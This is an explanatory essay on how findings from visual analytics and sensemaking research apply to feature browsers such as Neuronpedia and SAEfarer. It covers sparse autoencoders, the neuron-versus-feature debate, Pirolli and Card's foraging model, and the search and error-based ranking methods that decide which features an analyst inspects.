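# What research on visual analytics and sensemaking teaches about interfaces for interpreting AI models

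## What feature browsers show and what visual analytics studies

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies how a neural network turns inputs into outputs by examining its internal computations. Early researchers examined single neurons by hand and reported what they saw, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues. Researchers still examine a network's internal units, but software now prepares a page for each of thousands or millions of them. A feature browser is the interactive tool an analyst uses to find, inspect and test these units.

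Visual analytics is an older field that studies and designs interactive visual tools for reasoning about data. Its researchers have spent two decades watching analysts use such tools on intelligence reports, gene measurements and business records, and have recorded where analysts see patterns that do not exist. Someone who browses a model's features does similar work with similar tools, so these studies can help us judge how far to trust what that person finds.

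### Activations, features and sparse autoencoders

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) uses a small example, a model that sorts news articles into World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech. At the layer the paper examines, each token has 768 activations, and a person who reads through them will usually learn nothing.

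A feature is a direction or unit inside a model that researchers take to represent one concept and that is active to some degree on each input. Kerrigan and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to find features. An SAE is a small second network that rebuilds the model's activations from a few features in a large dictionary. Their dictionary has 6,144 features, eight times the number of activations, and at most 8 can be active on any token.

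The SAE has two halves. The encoder has 768 weights for each of the 6,144 features. It multiplies a token's activations by those weights and adds up the products, which gives every feature a score. The SAE keeps the eight highest scores and sets the rest to zero. In the decoder, each feature has a fixed direction, again a list of 768 numbers. The decoder multiplies the eight active directions by their scores and adds them together with a constant. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, write the result as

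x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

where x is the original list of activations, b the constant, fᵢ(x) the activation of feature i and dᵢ its direction. Training adjusts the weights to shrink the reconstruction error, the gap between the original activations and the rebuilt ones.

Sparsity makes the features worth reading. Without a constraint, an autoencoder with eight times as many features as activations could copy its input through arbitrary combinations of features. If only eight features can be active for each token, it can reconstruct the input well only when its feature directions match patterns that recur in the data, which researchers hope are concepts. Bricken and colleagues, who worked at Anthropic on a one-layer language model, penalized total feature activation instead of setting a fixed limit, so the number of active features in their SAE varies from token to token. With either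 method, the reconstruction is imperfect, and the browser has no page for whatever the active features miss.

One feature in the news classifier responds to sports statistics, but others are worse. Kerrigan and colleagues describe a poor feature as one that responds to several distinct concepts or shows no clear pattern. No formula reliably separates good features from poor ones, so someone has to read them. Bricken and colleagues searched for a single number they could use to judge whether an SAE was working, and found none that satisfied them. They also left open whether a model is in some sense made of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

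### A page in a feature browser

The best-known public browser is Neuronpedia, an open-source site that Johnny Lin created. Each feature has its own page, with a label near the top that briefly describes the feature. A person or a language model writes the label. For example, GPT-4o mini labeled one feature in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B "phrases related to website features and user engagement". In one of the site's labeling methods, Neuronpedia gives a language model only the 24 tokens around a strong activation, the token at the peak, and the ten output tokens that the feature promotes most.

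The page also lists those promoted tokens, under the heading of positive logits (a logit is the score a model gives to a possible next token). For the website feature, they include "Href" and "onLoad", which come from web code, but also "IRT", "797" and "ureau", which have no obvious theme. Another feature's list on Neuronpedia is more consistent. It starts with "filters", "filter" and "filtering", though it also includes "drill" and "489". The reader decides which tokens to count when interpreting a feature.

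The main part of the page shows top-activating examples, the snippets of text on which the feature was most strongly active, with the active tokens marked. A histogram shows how often the feature reached each level of activation, and the examples come from its far right end. A density figure gives the share of tokens on which the feature was active at all. The website feature was active on 0.006 percent of the tokens in a sample of 24,576 prompts with 128 tokens each, or roughly 190 tokens out of 3.1 million.

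The analyst can type a sentence into a test box below the examples and immediately see whether the feature responds. Neuronpedia's *SAE Features*, an older documentation page, recommends this as a way to validate theories about a feature. Kerrigan and colleagues point out that a snippet copied from the examples may fail to reproduce its original activation, because tokens outside the snippet had contributed to it. Each SAE also has a two-dimensional map with a dot for every feature, and a steering control lets the analyst turn a feature up or down and read what the model then writes.

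This layout dates from October 2023, when Bricken and colleagues published their features with browsable pages of examples and promoted tokens, and a map of 4,096 features from one SAE and 512 from a smaller one. Kerrigan and colleagues believe this was the first visual tool for ranking and exploring SAE features, and they trace two open-source successors and parts of their own browser, SAEfarer, to it. Neuronpedia's documentation still uses the term "Anthropic-style dashboard". Later tools mostly extend this layout. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), for example, link six views so that an analyst can start from a concept, pick an SAE, browse its features and then steer the output.

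Feature browsers' collections have grown much faster than their page design has changed. Neuronpedia now offers search over 50 million features and other directions, and in November 2026 it added 8.6 million individual neurons from nine models.

### Steering, patching and attribution graphs

Top-activating examples show what goes together with a feature. To learn what the feature does, researchers interfere with the model.

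Steering means raising or lowering a feature's activation while the model runs, to see how the output changes. The software adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations at one layer, and the multiple sets the strength. If steering with a supposed cat feature makes the model write about cats, the direction can cause that output at that strength, but this does not show that the model relies on the direction in ordinary text.

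Activation patching tests whether an activation affects a model's output by replacing it with the activation from another run. A researcher might run a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and on "The Colosseum is in", copy one layer's activations from the second run into the first, and check whether the answer changes from Paris to Rome.

An attribution graph is a diagram that estimates which features influenced other features and the output for a single prompt. In a common example, a model is asked to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and features for Texas lie on the path between "Dallas" and "Austin". The arrows are estimates, so researchers usually check the important ones by steering or patching.

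### Features or neurons

A feature browser has a page for each unit it shows, and in late 2026 researchers reopened the question of what that unit should be. The obvious candidate is the neuron, a single computing unit of the network. Researchers moved from neurons to SAEs because many neurons looked unreadable. Bricken and colleagues describe one that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, and another, in an image model, that responded to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over a combination of them. Under this hypothesis, researchers have to separate these concepts before they can read the network, and an SAE is a tool for doing that.

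In October 2026 Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread this evidence. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and had helped find the original examples. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, the new interpretation is that the cat-and-car neuron responded to a V shape that cats and cars share. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 percent of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) had one main job, and about 7 percent more had two related jobs. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the 90 percent figure depends on the thresholds, above all on how far into the weak activations one looks.

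In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap (2026) reached a compatible result by examining what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. One neuron is active on a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on a prompt about the fourth Gospel's author. These inputs look unrelated, but the neuron adds "John" to the output both times. The automated description of when it activates does not mention John, so an analyst using an ordinary feature browser would probably have labeled it polysemantic.

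Goodfire's technical follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), has firmer numbers than the essay. Switching off the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in one model raised its prediction error by only 2.9 percent. Using descriptions written by AI agents, a second model predicted with 95 percent accuracy whether a neuron would fire, though the comparison was against random text, which is lenient. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

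The sceptics make different complaints. Chris Potts of Stanford regards the essay as little more than a hunch, *Media Monitor* reports, while Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center puts the understood part of leading models' workings below 0.01 percent. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the switching-off test on 23 open models with the same 2.9 percent allowance. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons on each token, falling from 37.9 to 21.5 percent across the Gemma 3 family, but the biggest Gemma 3 still needs about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. Single neurons could therefore be readable while a full account of how a model handles one token gets longer as models grow. Results on usefulness are also mixed. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that neurons steered models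 about as well as trained methods did, but usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

The dispute is unresolved, but it has a limited effect on the analyst's work. Shone and Dunlap chose their neurons from top-activating passages, automated descriptions and readouts of what each neuron adds to the output, which are similar to the contents of an SAE feature page. Dropping the catalog would change the work more. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe an activation in prose and another to rebuild the activation from the description, so the analyst reads text instead of browsing a dictionary. Anthropic's interpretability team has also moved away from its long-term aim of decomposing models completely and toward nearer-term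 safety work, as Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026).

### What visual analytics studies

The statistician John Tukey argued in *Exploratory Data Analysis* (1977) that searching data for patterns nobody had specified deserved its own methods, many of them graphical. He compared this exploratory analysis to detective work, and confirmatory analysis, which tests a pattern stated in advance, to a trial. The distinction matters because the data that suggested a pattern cannot also independently test it.

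Visual analytics took its present form in intelligence work. After the September 11, 2001 attacks, the US Department of Homeland Security set up a research center to help analysts who had far too many reports and no settled question to answer. James Thomas and Kristin Cook edited its research agenda, *Illuminating the Path* (2005), which called for tools that combine automatic analysis with interactive displays and leave the judgment to a person.

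Visual analytics researchers study analysts in several ways. In controlled experiments, they plant a pattern in artificial data, so they know the correct answer, and count how many participants find it. In open-ended studies, participants explore a dataset and think aloud while the researchers count insights, each a single claim about the data. Some researchers analyze logs of clicks, and others follow experts through weeks of their own work. The easiest study to run is a short session with a few experts, such as Kerrigan and colleagues' pilot with five doctoral students. Researchers can learn from such a session that a control is confusing, but they can't tell whether a participant's conclusion is false unless they know the correct answer.

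### How far the comparison holds

The clearest similarity between feature browsing and the tasks visual analytics studies is the volume of data. Reading even 6,144 features at one minute each would take more than a hundred hours, and reading 50 million would take more than four hundred working years. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, treat manual reading as infeasible at that scale and use language models to label the features. Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026), in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, say the bottleneck has moved from learning features to discovering the interesting ones. The questions are also open-ended. Kerrigan and colleagues suggested that their participants look for "surprising or unintuitive features", an instruction that would suit any dataset in the visual analytics literature.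 Analysts also rely heavily on visual judgment, as when they decide that a column of snippets has one theme or that a cluster of dots is a family of related features.

The comparison is weaker for data, because someone studying a model can get more by typing a new sentence or processing another million documents, while an epidemiologist cannot rerun an outbreak. An analyst who forms a hypothesis on one body of text can test it on another with little effort, which makes confirmatory analysis far easier than in most research on people. The choice of text still matters, since earlier work that Shone and Dunlap cite found that explanations of neurons change with the dataset.

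Interventions are also easy to run. The *Neuron Persona Library*, a website, documents an experiment that pushed each of the 442,368 neurons in Qwen3-8B up and then down and asked the model "Who are you?" each time. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, the model said it was someone or something other than an AI, in one case a smallpox virus. Intelligence analysts can't experiment on the subjects of their reports in this way. The experiment answers a causal question about every neuron, but it also produces more replies than anyone can read. A language model sorted them, and no human has checked its categories.

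The hardest difference is that the user of a feature browser has to work out what each feature means, and the concept may have no name in English. In an ordinary dataset somebody has already defined the columns, so the analyst can ask how age relates to income. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Readers will disagree about whether this is a muddle or a single idea that grew. Tigges and colleagues concede that whether a neuron counts as polysemantic can depend on what one accepts as a single concept. Experiments with planted patterns score people against an answer that a person wrote down beforehand, so they offer little guidance for a unit whose correct description nobody has yet thought of.

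## How analysts build an explanation from data

Sensemaking is the process of searching for a representation of data and fitting the data into it to answer a question. Researchers have described this process in several ways, and three of their accounts bear directly on the design of analysis tools. An invented example illustrates all three. An analyst wants to know why a news classifier, like the one Kerrigan and colleagues studied, labels some Business stories as Sci/Tech. She has a few hundred mislabeled stories and a tool for browsing 6,144 features.

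### Changing the representation

*The Cost Structure of Sensemaking* (Russell, Stefik and colleagues, 1993) studied people doing long jobs with many documents. In its main case, a Xerox team set out in 1989 to design one training course covering 21 laser printers, each with 10 to 20 documents of 30 to 300 pages. The team needed to know what the printers had in common, so it designed a template for describing a printer and began to fill it in. The first template had no slots for components or ways of failing, and it did not show important differences between printers. The third had more structure but did not clearly separate subsystems from components, so two people could reasonably have described the same printer differently. The fourth allowed a clustering program to compare the printers and pick out the concepts they shared.

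Russell and colleagues found the same cycle in this and their other cases:

1. The analyst looks for a representation, such as a table or a set of categories, that captures the properties that matter.
2. She fills it with data.
3. She notices what they call residue: data that fit badly or have no place, and parts of the representation that stay empty.
4. She changes the representation to deal with the residue, and fills it in again.

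Cost drives the cycle. Russell and colleagues write the total cost of a job as a sum, which in plainer symbols is

C(total) = C(representation) + C(encoding) + C(finding) + C(task)

Analysts spend time and effort devising a representation, finding data, putting the data into the representation, and doing the job they wanted the result for. They change a representation when they expect the change to save more effort than it takes, or to improve the result enough to be worth it. At Xerox, extracting and encoding the data took over 75 percent of the project's time. The team accepted that because good records made the later comparison easy.

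The analyst with the news classifier might open the 200 features that are most active on the misfiled stories and sort them into three groups: gadgets, companies and money. One feature is active on "Google" and "Microsoft" in stories about earnings, lawsuits and new phones, so it belongs in two groups, as do a dozen others. Features like these, which don't fit the grouping, are called residue. She replaces the groups with a table that has two columns, one for who a story is about and one for what happened. She can now see a pattern in the misfiled stories, where features for technology companies are strongly active and features for financial events are weak. Going through the features again takes her ten hours, at three minutes each, but afterwards she can quickly check a new error against the pattern.

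The sum also helps explain why automatic feature labels may save less work than expected. A label is encoding done in advance, in a representation the analyst did not choose. For example, the label "names of technology companies" fills in her first column but not her second.

The evidence for this account is a set of case studies, several of them retrospective. Besides the printer team, Russell and colleagues diagram the work of a study group, a class of instructional designers and a business analyst, and they report the same cycle in all their studies. This consistency is limited support for the account, because "try a scheme, fill it in, revise it" would fit almost any careful work. They also had no comparison group that kept its first representation, so they can't show that changing it leads to truer conclusions. The instructional designers estimated that software let them explore about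 ten times as many orderings of topics as before.

### From sources to a report

Peter Pirolli and Stuart Card, two of Russell's coauthors, published the best-known model of intelligence analysis in 2005. It has two loops. In the foraging loop, the analyst searches outside sources, collects whatever looks relevant in a "shoebox", and extracts the useful pieces into an evidence file. In the sensemaking loop, she organizes the evidence in a schema, builds hypotheses from it, and turns the best one into a presentation. She can move in either direction, such as when she forms a hypothesis after reading a new document or looks for more documents because of a hypothesis she already has.

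Rojo's lecture slides on *The Sensemaking Process and Leverage Points for Analyst Technology* list three activities that compete for time during foraging: exploring widely, narrowing the collection, and reading what is left. Pirolli and Card's separate theory of how people make this trade-off, information foraging, treats search as an attempt to gain the most information per unit of time.

In the classifier case, the sources are the 6,144 features and the text they respond to. The 200 features the analyst opens are the shoebox, and the 40 or so whose examples she copies out are the evidence file. Her table is the schema. Her hypothesis is that the classifier relies on which company a story is about and largely ignores what the company did. After seeing the "Google" feature, she goes from the schema back to the sources to look for stories in which a bank launches an app. Russell and colleagues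 would describe the same episode as residue followed by a change of representation. Pirolli and Card add the collecting beforehand and the report afterwards.

They drew on think-aloud sessions and cognitive task analysis, in which researchers interview practitioners about the thinking their work requires. *Assisting People to Become Independent Learners in the Analysis of Intelligence* (Pirolli, 2006) describes one such task analysis, in which the team interviewed ten military analysts, with ten years' experience on average, about assignments they had already finished. One analyst, who knew nothing about the Philippines, had been given six weeks to judge whether its president would fall, and started with travel books. The first six analysts had mostly done short-term tactical work. The team then switched to four with experience of long-range questions, partly because the tactical cases did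 not contain problems that the technology it had in mind could help with. This choice makes sense for building a tool, but it also means that the diagram best fits the work the team hoped to support.

Interviews about past work have another weakness, because people remember a finished project as tidier than it was and can't report steps they never noticed. The interviewers also didn't know whether the analysts' conclusions had been correct. Pirolli himself calls the diagram "notional".

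### What field studies found

Kang and Stasko (2014), in *Characterizing the intelligence analysis process through a longitudinal field study*, followed three student teams at Mercyhurst College, which trains intelligence analysts, as each spent ten weeks on a client's question. The stages of the teams' work overlapped. They began searching before they knew what to look for and drafted findings while still collecting information. One team reworked its map of the problem until the seventh week. Another scored 180 people, companies and technologies in a spreadsheet, choosing the criteria as it went along. A team might have a polished report on one subtopic while it still had a pile of unread documents on another.

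Some researchers argue that Pirolli and Card described how information changes form on its way to a report, but left out how analysts work and why they jump between non-adjacent stages. Other observers had already reached a similar view. Studies of working analysts in Novel Intelligence from Massive Data, a US government research program, found that they closely mixed analysis with collecting data and writing reports.

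The objection is fair, though it applies more to the tools designers built from the model than to the model itself, which always had paths leading back and was offered as a starting point. Designers built software for single boxes of the diagram, so analysts had to move their work from program to program. Kang and Stasko's evidence is also limited. They studied fourteen students, served as one team's client, and relied mainly on group interviews and the teams' online records. They observed about three hours of meetings in person. Their study describes how the teams worked but doesn't show whether working that way produced better answers.

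Kang and Stasko's most useful finding for interpretability is that the hard part was deciding what data to collect, by what criteria, and how to frame the question. They had expected it to be analyzing the data once it was collected.

### Frames

In the third account, people interpret data through a "frame", which is a story, map or script they already have in mind. They fit data into the frame and adjust the frame to fit the data, and the frame also influences what they notice and treat as data. The psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues developed this account from studies of people such as nurses and fire commanders. *Instructional Methods for Training Sensemaking Skills* (Phillips and Battaglia, 2003) describes an earlier version, and *Making Sense of Sensemaking 2* (Klein, Moon and Hoffman, 2006) presents it as a general theory.

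Phillips and Battaglia describe a student pilot flying south over Ohio who believed he was on course. When a town looked too big, he supposed it had grown since the map was made. When a runway lay 20 or 30 degrees off its charted direction, he ignored the difference. He began to wonder when another was more than 45 degrees off, but his instruments showed him on course. Because of a faulty gyroscope, he was 30 to 40 miles too far east, but he accepted this only when he reached the Ohio River.

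The model has six activities, and the analyst with the classifier could go through all of them:

- She seeks a frame, and settles on the idea that gadget vocabulary pulls Business stories into Sci/Tech.
- She elaborates it by collecting more gadget features.
- The "Google" feature, active on a lawsuit with no gadget in it, makes her question it.
- She can preserve the frame by calling that feature polysemantic and moving on.
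- Or she compares the gadget frame with a second one, that the classifier goes by company.
- If the second explains more of the errors, she reframes, and features she had skipped as noise, such as those for stock symbols, become data.

A feature browser makes the fourth step easy. Some features really are polysemantic, so an analyst always has a plausible reason to set aside an example that doesn't fit. People can keep a frame this way long after the data should have made them doubt it.

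Experiments with small groups give this account some support. In a study reported by Phillips and Battaglia, six experienced and six inexperienced Army specialists explained a stream of situation reports. Both groups drew the same kinds of inference, although the researchers had expected the experts to reason in more complex ways. The experts knew more and could build richer stories. In a second study, ten Marine lieutenants improved after practicing ambush scenarios with mentors, but only highly specific knowledge about ambushes carried over to a new scenario. If these findings hold for interpretability, an analyst gains more from knowing the model and its training data than from general advice on how to reason.

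The six activities come from incidents that the model's developers collected and then explained. The model fits whether a person keeps a frame or drops it, since both preserving and reframing are among the six activities. It has no rule for when a misfit between data and frame will change someone's mind, which a tool designer would most like to know.

### Where feature browsers stop

Current browsers cover some of these steps well and others hardly at all.

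| Step | What a feature browser offers | What the analyst does elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Find candidate features | Search, rankings, maps | Record which searches she ran |
| Read a feature | Examples, promoted tokens, histogram | Note which examples she discounted |
| Set features aside | Saved lists | Note why each one is there |
| Encode them for her question | One general label per feature | Keep her own columns in a spreadsheet |
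| Notice a misfit | No comparison with her own categories | Remember the categories while reading |
| Regroup | Named bundles in attribution graphs, for one prompt | Revisit earlier features by hand |
| Compare hypotheses | Little or nothing | Keep them in a notebook or in her head |
| Test one | Test box, steering | Write down the prediction first |
| Present the result | Links to feature pages | Write the account |

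Browsers are best at supporting the foraging loop and running tests. In between, analysts build and revise categories, mostly outside the browser. When online systems were new, Russell and Stefik (1993) warned in a later draft of *The Cost Structure of Sensemaking* that if a system only retrieves information, people do most of the remaining work on other media, such as paper, and lose efficiency moving between them. The instructor at Mercyhurst had the same complaint about a mind-mapping tool, a source library and a wiki that did not connect to each other.

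A faster search lowers only the C(finding) term in the cost equation. The work of regrouping 200 features by hand may also affect the conclusion. An analyst who would need ten hours to change her categories has a strong reason to decide that the misfit does not matter. None of the studies above measured this effect, but it follows from Russell and colleagues' claim that people weigh the cost of a change against its benefit.

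### Weick and the person using the tool

The three accounts include little about who the analyst is or whom she answers to. In *Sensible AI*, Kaur, Adar and colleagues (2022) argue that interpretability research has also neglected this context, and that better explanations alone will always fall short. They propose rebuilding the field on the work of Karl Weick, an organizational theorist who studied how people restore order after a surprise. Weick held that people make sense of events in ways that protect their identity and suit their audience. They interpret events in hindsight, and their own actions shape what they see next. They do this while other activity continues, so interruptions and moods affect their interpretations. They rely on a few cues and stop when they have a story plausible enough to act on, whether or not it is accurate.

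Kaur and colleagues derive a claim about explanations of AI systems from each of these seven properties. In one example, a radiologist sees a highlighted X-ray beside a model's diagnosis of COVID-19. Some highlights fall on the lungs and others on marks from the imaging process that happen to predict the diagnosis. The radiologist sees this explanation before thinking about what it ought to look like, so they can easily find a story in which it makes sense. An analyst is in a similar position when a feature page puts the label at the top, because they read the label first.

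Their remedies come from organizations that avoid disasters in dangerous work, such as air traffic control. A tool could show complications instead of hiding them, or provoke doubt by listing the least important inputs where users expect the most important ones. People in different roles could examine the same output and argue about it, and staff could keep reporting failures after the system is in use.

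Kaur and colleagues did not test these claims on users. They illustrate them with vignettes and say they do not claim that Weick's properties caused the outcomes. It is hard to deny that the order of explanations "affects" understanding, but this does not help a designer choose an order. A more specific claim, that showing an explanation before users reflect harms their understanding, could be tested in a feature browser by hiding the label from half the users until they had written their own.

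Later work of this kind has mostly added frameworks. In *Clarity in Complexity*, Gagnon, de Regt and LaPointe (2025) use a literature review to argue that users and AI systems construct explanations together. Wolf (2021) had already done a qualitative study of machine-learning developers using a new interface, a group more like the users of feature browsers. Wolf proposed that designers aim for "explorability", since meanings emerge as people use a system.

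Weick's theory probably applies best to the doctors and officials who receive an AI system's output, because their trust and working conditions are a large part of the problem. Interpretability researchers have those problems too, but they also make claims about the model that may be false. Even after a team has reflected, argued and agreed on a description of a feature, the classifier may not use the feature that way.

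## Choosing which features to inspect

Kerrigan and colleagues gave each participant half an hour to explore their news classifier, which has 6,144 features. An analyst who spends a minute on each feature can read 30 in that time, or about 0.5 percent of them. If 60 of the features were relevant to her question and she picked features at random, she would have about a one in four chance of seeing any of the 60. *ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) used SAEs for the small language model Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 features at each of 26 layers. Thirty features are 0.007 percent of that total.

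In practice, she gets the 30 pages from a search box, a ranking or a map, so the method used to order the list largely determines what she finds.

### Overview first or search first

The best-known design rule for large collections comes from *The Eyes Have It* (Shneiderman, 1996): "Overview first, zoom and filter, then details-on-demand". The user looks at the whole collection, enlarges the interesting part, removes what doesn't matter, and opens single items once only a few dozen are left. The rule rests on design experience from ten projects that each led to the same discovery. The paper presents it as a starting point and reports no experiment comparing it to another order.

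The rule suits people browsing for unexpected patterns better than people who already know what they want. Shneiderman gives the example of a foreigner who knows the name New Orleans but not where the city is, and may do better with an alphabetical list than with a map.

In 2009, van Ham and Perer, in *Search, Show Context, Expand on Demand*, proposed a rule for people who start from one item. A fraud analyst, for example, wants to know what surrounds a suspicious bank account and has little use for a picture of every account in the bank. Their test system held more than 300,000 US federal court cases, linked by 3.3 million citations. The user searches for some words, picks one case as the focus, and sees a small group of related cases around it. Clicking on a case adds more of its neighbors. To choose which cases to show, the system gives each case x a degree of interest:

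interest(x) = importance(x) + match(x) + closeness(x)

Importance is higher for Supreme Court cases and for cases that many others cite. Match measures how well x fits the search words, and closeness falls as x gets further from the focus in the citation network. An obscure case also gains some importance from an important neighbor, so that the program can reach that neighbor through it.

One search combined religion and discrimination, with a 1980 case about a Texas barbers' board as the focus. There were 2,345 cases within two links of it, too many to draw. The display included *McDonnell Douglas v. Green*, an early ruling on discrimination by employers, though it did not match the search words or link directly to the focus. In another search, for "evolution", the focus was a case about the "evolution of common law", and the cases about Darwin were seven links away. The surrounding cases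 showed that the focus was a false match. A feature browser could help users spot false matches in the same way by showing which other features are active on the same texts.

van Ham and Perer call this evidence anecdotal, and neither of them is a legal expert. They also found that procedural cases with thousands of citations kept appearing whether or not they were interesting. Features that are active on almost every text would probably cause the same trouble in a browser that linked features by shared activity.

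An overview suits a question such as "What kinds of concept does this layer represent?", although the two-dimensional maps usually used as overviews have faults. Search suits a question such as "Is there a feature for sarcasm?" The analyst whose classifier labels Business stories as Sci/Tech has examples of a problem but no concept to search for, so she needs to start from those stories and see which features are active on them.

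### Information foraging

Both rules leave open how long to search and which pages are worth opening. Information foraging theory addresses this by treating a person looking for information like an animal looking for food. In Pirolli and Card (1995), in *Information Foraging in Information Access Environments*, the central quantity is the rate of gain:

rate = value found / (time searching + time reading)

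Suppose the analyst spends 10 minutes skimming 120 feature labels at 5 seconds each, then 20 minutes reading 10 feature pages at 2 minutes each. Four of the pages are useful, so she finds 4 in 30 minutes, or 8 an hour. A better ranking might put the 10 features she opens in the first 24 rows, which would cut the skimming to 2 minutes and raise her rate to about 11 an hour. Better labels might instead let her open only the four useful pages, which would raise it to about 13. She gains more from better labels here because reading a page takes much longer than skimming a row.

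The theory also covers when to stop. Useful items turn up at a steady rate in an unsorted list, but in a list sorted by relevance they come quickly at first and then thin out. The forager does best to leave when the current rate has dropped to the average across all the available lists. People should therefore leave a better-sorted list sooner. If a ranking wrongly puts an important feature in row 3,000, an analyst who follows this rule will stop before reaching it and never notice the mistake.

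A forager uses a similar calculation to decide which kinds of item to open. She ranks them by value per minute of reading, and adds a lower-ranked kind only if its rate is at least as high as her average so far. The number of lower-ranked items doesn't affect the decision. Pirolli and Card give the example of junk mail, which isn't worth reading however much of it arrives. Suppose polysemantic features yield one useful finding for every 20 minutes of reading, or 3 an hour. An analyst who averages 8 an hour elsewhere should then skip them all. This is sensible if she wants as many findings as possible, but her account of the model will then be based on the features that were easy to read.

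The evidence comes from Scatter/Gather, a program that sorts documents into clusters and shows a short summary of each. Pirolli and Card took their timings from four people, including themselves. In *Computational Models of Information Scent-Following in a Very Large Browsable Text Collection*, Pirolli (1997) reports that a rough version of the theory predicted how many clusters users would choose to within about 25 percent. Experts had already listed which documents were relevant to each task, so value was easy to count. Nobody has such a list for a model's features, so an analyst who misreads a feature will count the mistake as a gain.

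Pirolli uses the term "information scent" for the cues by which people judge what lies behind a link or a heading. Scatter/Gather often used four lines of text to convey the content of 100,000 documents, and users had to choose from those. In a feature browser, the label provides most of these cues. An analyst passes over a feature if its label is vague and looks for it in the wrong place if the label is wrong.

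### Searching the labels

The obvious way to find features in a collection of millions is to search their text labels. The search can match meaning as well as exact words. In ConceptViz, a model converts the analyst's query and each label into vectors of 3,072 numbers, and the software measures how closely their directions match. A search for "superhero" can then find a label about comic-book characters.

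The software compares the query only with a language model's description of the feature, not with the feature's activity. A search for "John" would miss the neuron Shone and Dunlap described, which adds "John" to a model's output, because its automated description does not mention the name. Li and colleagues describe a feature labeled "references to plants and plant-related topics" that was also strongly active on a text where "plant" meant a factory. Someone looking for features about industry would have no reason to open it.

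Search also fails when the analyst cannot name a concept or has not thought of it, and her query may be ambiguous. "Interest", for example, can mean a charge on a loan, a hobby or attention. ConceptViz uses GPT-4o to suggest better wordings, which helps with ambiguity but not with concepts she has not thought of.

### Ranking by activity and by error

A ranking requires no query. The simplest kind sorts features by a statistic of their activity, such as the activation rate, which Kerrigan and colleagues define as the share of texts in which at least one token activates the feature. Sorting from highest to lowest puts common features first, and these may be about punctuation only. Sorting from lowest to highest puts rare features first, but only those active somewhere in the sample. The Neuronpedia feature for website language was active on about 190 of 3.1 million tokens. A feature a thousand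 times rarer would most likely not be active on any of them, so there would be no examples from which to write a label.

Kerrigan and colleagues wanted a ranking tied to what their classifier gets right and wrong. Their browser, SAEfarer, takes all the articles that activate a feature and builds a confusion matrix, a table that counts articles by the category the model predicted and the category in the dataset's labels. The analyst chooses a predicted category and a true one, and the software scores each feature as

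score = articles in the chosen cell / all articles that activate the feature

To study her misfiled stories, she would choose Sci/Tech as the prediction and Business as the truth. If a feature is active on 50 articles and 20 of them are Business stories that the model called Sci/Tech, it scores 40 percent. She could also use two wildcards, "Any" for every category and "Different" for every category except the one in the other box.

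| Predicted | True | Features rise to the top if many of their articles are |
|---|---|---|
| Sci/Tech | Business | Business stories that the model calls Sci/Tech |
| Sports | Any | stories that the model calls Sports, rightly or wrongly |
| Business | Different | stories that the model wrongly calls Business |
| Different | Sci/Tech | Sci/Tech stories that the model puts elsewhere |
| Any | Different | errors of any kind |

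This ranking is a better starting point than a search box for someone who has a problem but no concept to search for. It still misses several kinds of feature. The score is the share of a feature's active articles that are errors, so a feature active on 10 articles, 6 of them errors, ranks far above one active on 2,000 articles, 200 of them errors, even though the second is active on about 33 times as many errors. Features active on few articles can also reach the top by chance.

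The score counts an article that barely activates a feature as much as one that activates it strongly. One feature in the news classifier responded most strongly to nuclear weapons, but at lower levels it seemed to respond to international conflict in general. The feature's rank may therefore reflect the broader concept, while the examples on the page show the narrower one.

SAEfarer's ranking can also miss a feature that contributed to an error by being inactive, because it scores each feature only on the articles that activate it. Such a feature will have a low score, as will thousands of unrelated features. In the misfiled stories, the features for financial events were weak, which may be why the classifier went wrong. The analyst could look for these features by comparing correctly and incorrectly classified Business stories directly, which requires a different ranking.

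Kerrigan and colleagues note that their scores show only correlation. A feature for smartphones could top the list because smartphones confuse the classifier, or because stories about smartphones also contain something else that confuses it. Some high error rates may also come from wrong labels in the dataset rather than errors by the model.

### From a concept to a tested feature

ConceptViz addresses an earlier choice, which SAE to open. A language model can have a separate SAE for every layer, and a concept may be clearer at one layer than at another. Li and colleagues compare the query with every feature label in every SAE and take the 10, 100 and 1,000 closest matches overall. At each of these three cutoffs, they rank the SAEs by how many of the matches each one supplies. They then average the three ranks:

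average rank = (rank at 10 + rank at 100 + rank at 1,000) / 3

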